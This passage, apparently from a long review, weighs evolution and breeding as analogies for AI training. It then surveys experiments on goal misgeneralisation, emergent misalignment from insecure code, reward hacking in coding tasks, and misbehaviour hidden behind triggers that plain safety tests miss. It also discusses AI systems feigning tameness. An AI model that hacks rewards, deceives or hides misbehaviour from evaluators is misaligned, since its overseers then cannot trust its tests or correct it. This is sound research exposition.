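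This is a good defence of optimality models as a research method, but it weakens them as evidence that evolution is predictable. If a failed prediction always counts against the constraints and never against the assumption that selection optimises, successful predictions give that assumption little support. A revised model is more convincing if independent evidence supports the revision. An early model of dung fly mating assumed that a male's sperm directly pushed out his rivals' sperm, and it predicted that very small males would mate for much longer than they do. Studies of the female's anatomy and of labelled sperm then showed that new sperm first enters a separate chamber, and that the female's movements carry it into storage. When researchers included this in the model, its predictions came close to the observed mating times for males of all sizes.

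The forecasts for stick insects and snails are less open to this objection, because using withheld years and neighbouring shores leaves researchers less freedom to choose a convenient explanation. But the stick insect researchers already had the data they withheld, and the snail predictions appeared in the same paper as the results. Vaccine forecasts are a harder test, because health authorities have to act on them before the season begins.

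### What the forecasters knew besides the objective

Fisher came closest to predicting from the objective alone. He added only two assumptions, that every offspring has two parents and that parents can pass on a tendency to produce more of one sex. His conclusion applies to a huge range of species because it requires so few assumptions.

The other predictions required much more information. Hamilton had to know where the wasps mate and how many mothers share a patch. His theory works so well in wasps partly because a mother can choose the sex of each egg by fertilising it or not. *Beyond sex allocation* notes that biologists still dispute whether vertebrates adjust their sex ratios in this way. Darwin worked from the orchid, Alexander from termites and a good knowledge of tropical soils and plants, and Parker from measurements of the flies. The forecasts for influenza, stick insects and snails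 relied on data from earlier years or from nearby populations that had already evolved.

Modellers also choose traits that ought to be predictable. Orzack and Sober (1994) point out in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* that modellers favour traits such as feeding behaviour and sex ratios, which are so closely tied to reproductive success that selection seems bound to produce a stable result. Success with these traits is a poor guide to how well the same methods would predict an ornament, or a taste for something that didn't exist when the taste evolved.

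Forecasts based on past outcomes work only while the future resembles the past. The yearly changes in how common the stripe is come from variants that the stick insects already have, but Nosil and colleagues found that evolution over longer periods also depends on which new mutations happen to arise. The snails, too, had access to genes that had already proved useful on wave-swept rocks. Garcia Castillo and colleagues expect predictions to be much less successful for pollution or extreme temperatures that no population of a species has recently experienced, because there would be no neighbouring population to base them on.

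## Whether evolution is a good guide to AI training

The forecast for the Swedish islet relied on other snails of the same species. Forecasts about AI based on evolution extrapolate further, because they treat one kind of process as evidence about another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection produced minds with aims other than its objective, that gradient descent is also an optimiser, and that it will therefore produce AI systems with aims their developers neither chose nor foresaw. Even if everything they say about squirrels and sucralose is true, this last step could still fail if the mismatch came from some feature of evolution that AI training lacks.

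The writer Kaj Sotala, while debating defenders of the comparison, distinguished two conclusions that people draw from it. The weak one is that a trained system may stop, to some unknown extent, doing what its training favoured when its circumstances change. The strong one is that evolution shows this change in behaviour will be catastrophic by default. Sotala accepts the weak conclusion and rejects the strong one. One defender replied that the weak version was the only argument anyone needed.

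### Genomes, brains and networks

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that selection never adjusted human values directly. It changed genes, which build a brain with certain ways of learning and built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of sweet food. The brain then learns from experience what to want. If we knew how a particular person learns, what she finds rewarding and what has happened to her, we would learn nothing more about her values from studying evolution, because it affected them only through her brain and surroundings. Gradient descent directly alters the weights of the network that does the thinking, much as learning alters the connections in a brain. Pope therefore thinks we should compare AI training with learning during a human life.

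Evolution and AI training differ greatly in scale. The online supplements to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put the human genome at 3 billion DNA letters, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times as much as the genome. Selection also changes the genome only once a generation, whereas a brain that updated twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whom the *IABIED Book Review* quotes at length, conclude that selection has only coarse control over an animal's motives, because the genome contains nothing that the animal learns during its life.

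Pope also thinks human lives provide better evidence than human evolution. Billions of people have grown up in different circumstances, and psychologists can study them now, but our species evolved only once and nobody recorded the conditions. When he first made the argument, his thinking about how values arise gave about 60 per cent of the weight to human learning and about 4 per cent to evolution. He later said he had shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning.

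The problem also arises in human learning because, as Pope accepts, people don't simply pursue whatever their brains reward. Most of us would refuse to press a button that gave us endless pleasure but killed someone we loved. But he thinks the mismatch follows a familiar pattern, because people go on valuing the things they learned to love. Someone who grew up with a dog she loved would probably not get rid of dogs if she became immensely powerful. This is more reassuring than the ice cream example, but it assumes that an AI learns to love what its developers reward, as a child with a human brain often does.

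His most important point is that evolution could not have made people care about inclusive fitness as such. No early human had the concept, so early humans couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection had no variation to act on. A language model, however, can learn what honesty is from its training text, and developers can then reward honest answers. This explains why nobody craves inclusive fitness, but it doesn't explain why selection didn't make having as many children as possible our overriding aim, since early humans knew what children were.

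Pope adds that modern humans grew up in the modern world rather than being moved there from the ancestral one, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. This is a fair description of the values we learn, but it fits built-in rewards less well, because someone may like ice cream the first time she tastes it, without any retraining.

The *IABIED Book Review* defends the comparison by pointing out that some AI training also has two levels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model corresponds to the built-in rewards, and the second stage corresponds to learning within a lifetime. The parallel holds only loosely, because developers can test the reward model and replace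 it if it predicts badly, and the language model has already learned from huge amounts of text before the second stage begins.

A closer parallel to evolution would be an automatic search for new learning methods, with each candidate trained from scratch. Steven Byrnes, whose argument the review summarises, expects engineers to design the methods themselves. Engineers invented most of today's methods, which are often simple enough for people to design, and a search that trained a large model for every candidate would be extremely expensive.

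Buckman, unlike Pope, thinks gradient descent resembles evolution more than learning. But the mathematical similarity to evolution concerns only the direction of each step. It doesn't show whether the steps change a genome that builds a brain or the network that does the thinking. In *optimisation selective versus predictive*, a contributor notes that gradient descent, unlike evolution, has no pool of competing candidates, and mentions a study in which an evolutionary method gave a language model different behaviour from gradient descent.

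### Traits that selection favoured

Sotala's objection is to the idea that fitness was ever the target. Suppose that a breeder has 100 moths and prefers light ones. One gene has a light variant and a dark variant, and the light variant makes up 60 per cent of the copies. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If every chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation receives

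light: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400

dark: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600

The light variant has risen to 67.5 per cent. There were 120 light copies and 80 dark ones at the start, so their fitnesses are 45 and 32.5. But the breeder was selecting for pale wings, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly she favoured them. Sotala thinks the same is true in nature, where birds and soot take the breeder's place. He adds that the traits that nature selects for keep changing. Dark peppered moths did better when English cities were sooty, and light ones did better again when the air became cleaner.

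Selection favoured traits in our ancestors such as caring for children, wanting sex and feeling jealous, and people still have all of these. Sotala points out that some foraging societies have long limited their families through infanticide or neglect, so contraception is less of a break with the past than is usually assumed. Sex alone never produced surviving descendants, because babies die unless somebody wants to look after them. In a survey he cites, 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them. Sotala thinks an AI might keep a selected trait even more reliably than humans have kept parental care if its developer rewards the same behaviour throughout training, because that is more consistent than natural selection.

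One commenter agreed with most of this biology but still found evolution a reasonable comparison. Some drives, such as the one to breathe, come with a fixed behaviour, but people have to work out how to act on others, such as curiosity or the fear of death. As they learn more, what they do can change completely. People had always hated disease, but until recently nobody could try to eradicate smallpox. An AI might likewise keep all its drives and still do things its developers had never seen. Sotala replied that an ancient audience would have understood the wish to eradicate a disease and might have celebrated the doctors. We might be happy with an AI whose behaviour changed only in that way.

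Another commenter pointed out that a man can have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, with far less effort than it takes to raise one, yet very few men try. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the past, so selection had never favoured donating to them. This explains the behaviour, but Sotala thereby conceded much of the commenter's point, since most men who know how to leave more descendants aren't interested in doing so. The commenter also argued that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother still bears the burden and danger of pregnancy.

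A third commenter asked what observation could count against Sotala's approach. If we list traits that humans have and then say that selection favoured them, we will always find that humans kept them. To use the approach for forecasting, we would have to name the selected trait beforehand and at the right level of detail. Someone watching a poor farming village might have thought that selection favoured either "caring for children" or "having as many children as one can feed", but only the first has persisted well.

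Soares has responded by separating two claims. The first, which he thinks should be uncontroversial, is that humans are not trying to maximise their fitness. He asks whether we would agree to die if somebody then used our atoms to build a machine that spread our genes as widely as possible. A fitness maximiser would gladly agree. Soares grants that many people care deeply about their children, but doubts that they would stop caring if their children somehow gave up their genomes.

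His second claim is that a future shaped by an AI that cared about goodness only as much as we care about fitness would not be good. Small differences in aims can matter far more when someone has the power to pursue them to an extreme. This claim needs more support than the first, and not everyone who compares evolution with AI training accepts it. One critic pointed out that there are now billions of humans, so our genes have done extremely well if we simply count copies. But even he gave only a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the world would still score well on fitness if one medieval person had gained total power over it. He hoped for many AI systems whose differences would average out, so his optimism depends on how power is distributed as well as on how closely each system matches its objective.

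### Breeders and developers

Before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested comparing AI training to animal breeding instead of natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately, as breeders do. He thought that if someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would "quite likely" stay that way across the range of abilities humans have now. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might not fail until their descendants were far more capable than any living person. He still thought it could eventually fail, so his argument concerns how far developers can get before that happens and how much help they might have by then.

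A later post on selective breeding uses dogs to develop the idea. Breeders controlled the conditions in which dogs lived as well as which ones had puppies, much as developers choose a model's training text and practice tasks. According to the post, domestication made dogs calmer than wolves, with smaller adrenal glands, and gave them a strong hormonal response to human faces. The post argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding because it adjusts every weight and doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. Developers can also change what they reward, whereas nobody can change the reward a human brain gets from cruelty or cheating. Even so, a superintelligent dog might not be safe, according to the post, because it might prefer owners who were better at loving dogs and replace humans with them.

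Breeding also allows inspection and repeated attempts. Suppose that each round of selection leaves a serious fault in one case out of five and that an independent check catches nine faults in ten. The chance that a fault survives both is

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

or 2 per cent. If the check examines only behaviour that training has already corrected, it may catch none of the remaining faults, and the chance stays at 20 per cent. Breeders have an advantage here, because they live with their animals for years. A developer may have to judge a system before it has the powers that would make a fault dangerous.

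A member of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, used the example of the tiger in a personal reply to Christiano. A tiger's bright orange coat looks like poor camouflage to humans, but the deer it hunts can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, and being obvious to humans didn't count against them. Developers may likewise remove every fault their tests can detect and leave others in place. Dog breeders start from an animal whose body and brain they know fairly well, while developers start with random weights. Even so, breeders who wanted only a flat face produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

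A critic replied that this answer, which included a drawing of many strange shapes that all passed the same test, made training sound more arbitrary than it is. Networks tend to learn relatively simple patterns that fit their data, so the number of patterns that would pass is a poor guide to which one training will find. If training were that arbitrary, it would be hard to explain why it produces useful assistants. The critic still thought advanced AI extremely dangerous, because we may not know which data would lead to the behaviour we want. In the tiger's case, we would have needed to know that it would be seen by others besides deer.

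The best-known example of unplanned traits comes from foxes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing parents by how tamely they behaved towards people. After several generations, some of the young foxes wagged their tails at people and whined for attention. Some also had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, although nobody had selected for these traits. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had altered hormones that affect many parts of a growing animal.

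In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this account. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century and some foxes already had white patches. They also doubted that the other changes had followed from tameness as neatly as people usually say. Researchers who worked on the experiment replied that Canadian ancestry doesn't explain why their tame foxes differed from unselected farm foxes.

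The disagreement matters because the two explanations lead to different forecasts. In Lande's model of ornaments, the ratio B/G gave the change in female preference per unit change in tail length, and breeders can use the same ratio for tameness and white patches. If the ratio is a quarter, four units of added tameness bring one unit of white colouring. A breeder who had measured this ratio could have predicted the white patches if Belyaev was right, but if the patches came from the founders, she would have needed to know the founders' history. Both sides accept that selection for tameness produced tame foxes, so the case supports Christiano on the selected trait and his critics on the foxes' other traits.

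### Domesticated and feral AI

Yudkowsky and Soares compare selection with the training of a single system, whereas Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection will act on populations of AI systems as companies copy some and abandon others. AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and new ones inherit features from old ones, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects AI to be selfish and domineering because natural selection usually favours selfish creatures.

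In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have often produced obedient animals by not breeding aggressive ones. The conditions require that some variants leave more copies than others, but don't specify who or what determines which ones do. Hendrycks's argument requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors for qualities they want.

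Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, changes are small, and nobody directs them. AI development differs in each of these ways. Companies copy ideas from one another, so a new system inherits from many others besides its predecessor. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once. They also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich argue, using GPT-4 as their example, that people still controlled how AI systems reproduced, which is the usual test of whether an animal is domesticated.

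Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to attack, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Companies racing for customers might also choose badly, though Boudry and Friederich deny that market competition has to favour selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they had "gone feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power.

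A system clever enough to understand how people select it might pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would already need selfish aims to deceive people for selfish reasons, so the argument may be circular. Their reply works against Hendrycks's claim that selection creates the selfishness. It doesn't address the argument that a system would protect itself as a means to some other aim, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system continues to exist. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave that argument aside, so they show only that competition among AI systems isn't enough to make them selfish, not that they won't be selfish.

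### Human writing and robot arms

None of these comparisons includes anything like the text from which language models learn. Evolution had no examples of the behaviour it favoured, and neither breeders nor parents can teach a young animal what they want with trillions of words of text. The *IABIED Book Review* summarises the hopeful case that people express their values constantly in books and conversations, so a model trained on these will understand human values well before it can do anything very dangerous. On this view, human values also can't be too complicated to learn, because nearly everyone in a society learns most of its values.

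Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models learn about human values but deny that this makes the models share them. They point out that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They compare a language model to someone locked in a box who has to predict a conversation between two aliens, with trillions of examples to learn from. That person could become very good at predicting the aliens without coming to care about what they care about.

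The post on selective breeding concedes that a model that has only learned to predict text can imitate cruel people as well as kind ones, and could recite a document about good values without acting on it. But it argues that further training can connect the model's concepts to its behaviour. For example, developers can train a model to notice when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently question it. A breeder can't do this with a dog, because dogs have no concept of an irrational belief. Human text thus gives developers a better chance of rewarding the right thing, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt what they reward as an aim.

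Yudkowsky and Soares also use the differences between AI and living things to support their argument. In the supplements to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of a robot arm. Someone who knew only living arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin to bend and blood for energy. Our arms have these mostly because they were easy for evolution to build, whereas engineers used metal and electricity. By the same reasoning, if kindness was an easy solution for evolution in primates living in small groups, we have no reason to expect it from a process that uses different materials to solve different problems.

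Yudkowsky and Soares apply this even to the small size of the genome, which Pope's side finds reassuring. Our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends. A full guide to when betrayal helps would not fit into a few genes, so the simplest way to make an ape seem like a good friend was to make it one. A network trained by gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate patterns, so it could learn what a friend would say in each situation without becoming friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares think recreating tribal life in a simulation would not solve this, and they would expect different results even if natural selection started again from jellyfish. They also note that most animals aren't kind in the way humans can be. Male lions, for instance, often kill other males' cubs.

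The argument removes one reason to expect kindness, but it doesn't show that kindness is unlikely. Training might still produce it in another way, such as through the human text. A robot arm has no blood, but it has joints and a grip because its makers needed it to bend, lift and hold things. Someone who knew what the arm was for could have predicted those features. We can't tell from the comparison whether kindness is more like the blood or the grip. It is like the grip if a system must actually care about people to treat them well in every situation its developers reward, but it may be like the blood if the system can earn the same score by merely sounding kind.

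Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently use evolution as a warning about AI while stressing how much AI differs from it. Evolution and AI training both adjust something step by step according to its outward results, without foresight, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this is enough to produce unintended aims. They think kindness needed the parts of human history that AI training leaves out. But they have to show that the shared features caused the mismatch between human aims and evolution's objective. Pope thinks the two-step route through the genome caused it, and if so, the warning doesn't carry over to AI.

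### How much evolution can tell us about AI

Contraception shows that a process can select for something without producing minds that want it. This is true however much AI training differs from evolution, and whether or not Sotala is right that parental care has lasted. But few AI developers believe that a training objective always becomes the system's aim. They want to know how often it fails to, and how serious the failures are.

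Evolution is much weaker evidence about that. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how surprising the human case would have been if AI training were usually reliable:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if training is unreliable / chance of the evidence if it is reliable)

Suppose someone thinks training is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. She then considers the fact that humans don't pursue inclusive fitness, which she thinks was 99 per cent likely if training is unreliable. If Pope is right that evolution could never have made early humans value a concept they lacked, this fact was nearly as likely if training is reliable, perhaps 95 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, and her estimate that training is unreliable rises from 50 to 51 per cent. If she rejects Pope's argument and thinks the fact was only 30 per cent likely if training is reliable,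 her estimate rises to 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about human behaviour can disagree about what it implies for AI. The strong conclusion, that catastrophe is the default, needs a figure close to 30 per cent for reliable training and a further reason to think that the mismatch would be disastrous.

Evolution roughly matches the blind, gradual adjustment of AI training but has no counterpart to the developer. Selective breeding does have one, the breeder, and it also gives a realistic warning that training may produce traits the developer didn't choose. Human learning is closer to training in another way, since brains and neural networks both learn by changing their connections. None of the three includes a learner that starts with random weights and reads a large part of what humanity has written, so where they lead to different predictions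 about such a system, the best evidence is how trained networks behave.

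## Experiments on what trained AI systems learn from an objective

When training data fit two targets equally well, as in the helpfulness example from the supplements to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, researchers can investigate what a model has learned much as biologists replay evolution. They train several networks on the same objective, either keeping everything else the same or changing one thing, and compare how the networks behave on inputs unlike those in training. Many of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means further training a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text on a much smaller set of examples.

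### A hundred copies of one language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in the random starting weights of a small added component that turns BERT's output into a verdict. On new sentence pairs like those used in training, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. Two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the pairs on average.

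The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. A model can do well on the training task by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. The shortcut fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

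*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies. The copies fell into two groups, one that made some use of grammar and one that treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. The groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which correspond to separate peaks on a fitness landscape. As with the two clashing mutations, small accidents during training determined which basin each copy reached.

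In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification". A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well under the training conditions but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in several fields, including medical imaging and genomics.

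The copies of BERT were more alike than the range from 0 to 66 per cent suggests. Their accuracy varied widely in only one of the test's six main categories of sentence pair. Researchers had also built the test after working out which shortcuts such models were likely to learn. A forecaster who knew the data and the network could therefore have predicted the kind of mistake, but not which copies would make it.

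### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation because the agents had kept their skill at the game but were using it to pursue a proxy.

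Training on more varied levels largely solved the problem. The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often agents ignored it. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins scattered over just the last fifth of each level later found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also learned to pursue the coin when it kept training on levels where the coin had moved, even though it received no reward information on those levels.

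A forecaster who noticed that the coin in CoinRun never moved could have named both possible targets, the coin and the right-hand end of the level. The reward didn't distinguish between them, so the outcome was hard to predict from the objective. But it was fairly regular, and after watching one agent run past the coin, she could have predicted what the next would probably do. The remedy also depends on noticing which two things coincide. This is easy in a game with a handful of objects, but much harder in training data that includes a large part of everything people have written.

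### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code. Each request came with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it, and the objective was to reproduce these answers. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

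The best-known figure for how often this happened is 20 per cent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this figure comes from eight questions Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is still high for a model whose new training examples contained only code.

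Betley's team surveyed other researchers before publication, and those researchers considered the result highly surprising. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest this is because people would describe the training task in words such as "producing insecure code", which are quite different from the words they would use for the result, such as "being generally evil". If the network represents the two as closely related, our descriptions are a poor guide to what it will learn.

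Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. It also appeared in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded wrong answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. One part, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

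On this account, the model had already learned about malicious characters from human writing, and training on bad advice made it act more like one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar components in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The explanation is plausible, and the experiments that strengthen or weaken the components support it well. But researchers worked it out after seeing the result, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

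### Attempts to repeat the result

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 models whose weights are public. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then repeated the experiment with different random choices. Two models became clearly more misaligned both times and three did so once, so the GPT-4o result did not hold reliably for most of the 12. Larger models were generally more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67), and the two affected both times were among the largest.

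The length of training also mattered. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had first learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task. In one of these runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached that level by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. Two developers could therefore use the same model, data and objective and end up with very different products because one stopped training earlier.

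Small details of the data can mislead researchers about how long the effect lasts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few harmless examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this apparent cure depended on the length of the answers. Once the researchers had made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained one model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes during training. They tested whether any schedule would teach the model to give the bad financial advice without making it harmful elsewhere. None did so to any meaningful extent at a similar training loss. Unlike the copies of BERT, these runs all seem to have produced similar behaviour, though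 the study covers only one model and one dataset for this question.

### The same behaviour with a different description

Betley's team also ran a control experiment in which they kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on this version gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. Since both sets of models were trained to produce the same code, the difference must have come from the requests. The team suggested that someone who secretly puts flaws into another person's code seems malicious, while someone who supplies flawed examples to a teacher does not.

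In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported a similar result for reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The team studied models trained with the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products, and found that learning to hack coding tasks could make a model misaligned more broadly. Models showed much less of this misalignment when the training prompt said that hacking was allowed, although training rewarded the same behaviour. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

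These two experiments are stronger evidence about objectives than the original result, because they held the answers or the rewards fixed and still yielded different products. Nobody could have predicted the difference from the scoring rule alone, but someone who also knew the prompts might have. A developer who knows of the effect can use it deliberately, as Anthropic has.

However, the better-behaved models may only look safe. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisited the teaching experiment and put the standard questions into prompts that resembled the training requests, mentioning a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1, which had given almost no harmful answers before, now gave them 7.1 per cent of the time, while copies trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3 per cent, so the strength of the hidden effect varies between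 models.

Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them on the same questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as code.

| Model and share of insecure code in training | Harmful answers, plain questions | Harmful answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
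| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have thought that GPT-4o was almost completely safe. Ofria had the same problem with the digital organisms that behaved well only when they detected a test, although the language models were under no selection to hide anything. Further training on harmless conversations helped much more. Wang and colleagues had suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 examples, but only in 0.41 per cent of answers with the code format.

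Their strangest result concerns a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on it with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. In nine copies, training with this instruction kept the persona from appearing when there was no instruction. The persona came back almost every time the original instruction was present, and at substantial rates when the instruction was never to adopt an unexpected character. When the instruction was to be funny while role-playing, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. A forecaster could reasonably have guessed that the training instruction would trigger the persona, but it is hard to see how she could have guessed that the opposite instruction would too, or which copies would respond to a request for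 humour.

### Forecasts made before training

If the training data matter so much, a careful reader of the data might be able to predict the side effects. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase one of these behaviours. The researchers then trained the models and measured the results.

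They scored forecasters mainly by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the behaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model that will be trained, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| The best of 17 leading language models, given instructions but no practice | 0.65 |
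| A language model trained on earlier cases | 0.68 |
| A formula that combines four pieces of information | 0.80 |

The formula uses a language model's ratings of how consistently the dataset encourages the behaviour and how strongly it encourages bad behaviour of any kind. It also includes how often the behaviour increased in earlier runs and how often the model already shows it. Chen and colleagues tested the formula on new datasets and on models stronger than those used to build it.

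A score of 0.80 is well above chance but not good enough to rely on. When half the cases were positive, the formula classified 69.7 per cent correctly. In the original test set, only about 22 per cent were positive. Suppose a developer has 1,000 cases like these, and the formula is right about 69.7 per cent of both the positive and the negative ones. It would catch 153 of the 220 real problems and raise 236 false alarms, so its warnings would be correct only

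153 / (153 + 236) ≈ 39 per cent

of the time. This could still help her decide which models to examine first.

The forecasts also concern answers to multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than real conversations. When Chen and colleagues used the formula's ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions in most cases but showed no clear benefit in longer, open-ended conversations. The formula can only be used to predict behaviours that someone has put on the list.

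Fine-tuning can change a model's favourite animal or politician as a side effect, even after people and language models have removed every training example visibly connected to it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes from the model's internal activity. Without changing the weights, they averaged this activity while the model read the data, added a multiple of the average to its activity while it answered a question, and recorded how its answers changed. The table gives their main results for one model, Qwen3-14B.

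| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the changes for pandas and the United Kingdom well. For Reagan it got the direction right but badly underestimated the change, and for New York it predicted a small rise when the preference almost disappeared. The researchers tried a range of multiples and used the best result as their prediction, so even the successes are weaker evidence than forecasts fixed beforehand would be. Neither searching the data for keywords nor asking a language model to judge the data detected any of the four changes.

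*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) also includes a study in which participants predicted what behaviour each of 64 datasets would produce. A dataset could produce several behaviours, so the researchers had to decide whether predicting any of them counted as correct, or only predicting the one they had been aiming for. This is the problem of level of detail again, and the choice can affect a forecaster's score. The datasets also came from a process meant to find surprising side effects, so, like the ice cream example, they are a poor sample for estimating how often ordinary training surprises people.

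Forecasts tend to work better when they concern what training is meant to achieve. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's performance after fine-tuning from the properties of the dataset and a short trial run, and did so better than existing methods across more than 1,300 runs. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that the more easily a simple formula could read the underlying facts from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, the better the model extended new knowledge to cases it had not been taught. The correlation was about 0.93 in repeated runs of one model. But knowing whether a model will extend a fact correctly doesn't help a developer predict whether it will start giving dangerous advice.

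### Knowledge of data and earlier cases

These results are less surprising to a forecaster who also knows the data and earlier cases, as developers usually do. She could have said which mistake to look for in both the BERT and the CoinRun experiments. Emergent misalignment was a surprise in 2025, but a developer who now trains a large model on secretly harmful answers has good reason to check for it. On this view, the results are no more surprising than the white patches on Belyaev's foxes, which a breeder could have expected after seeing them in an earlier litter.

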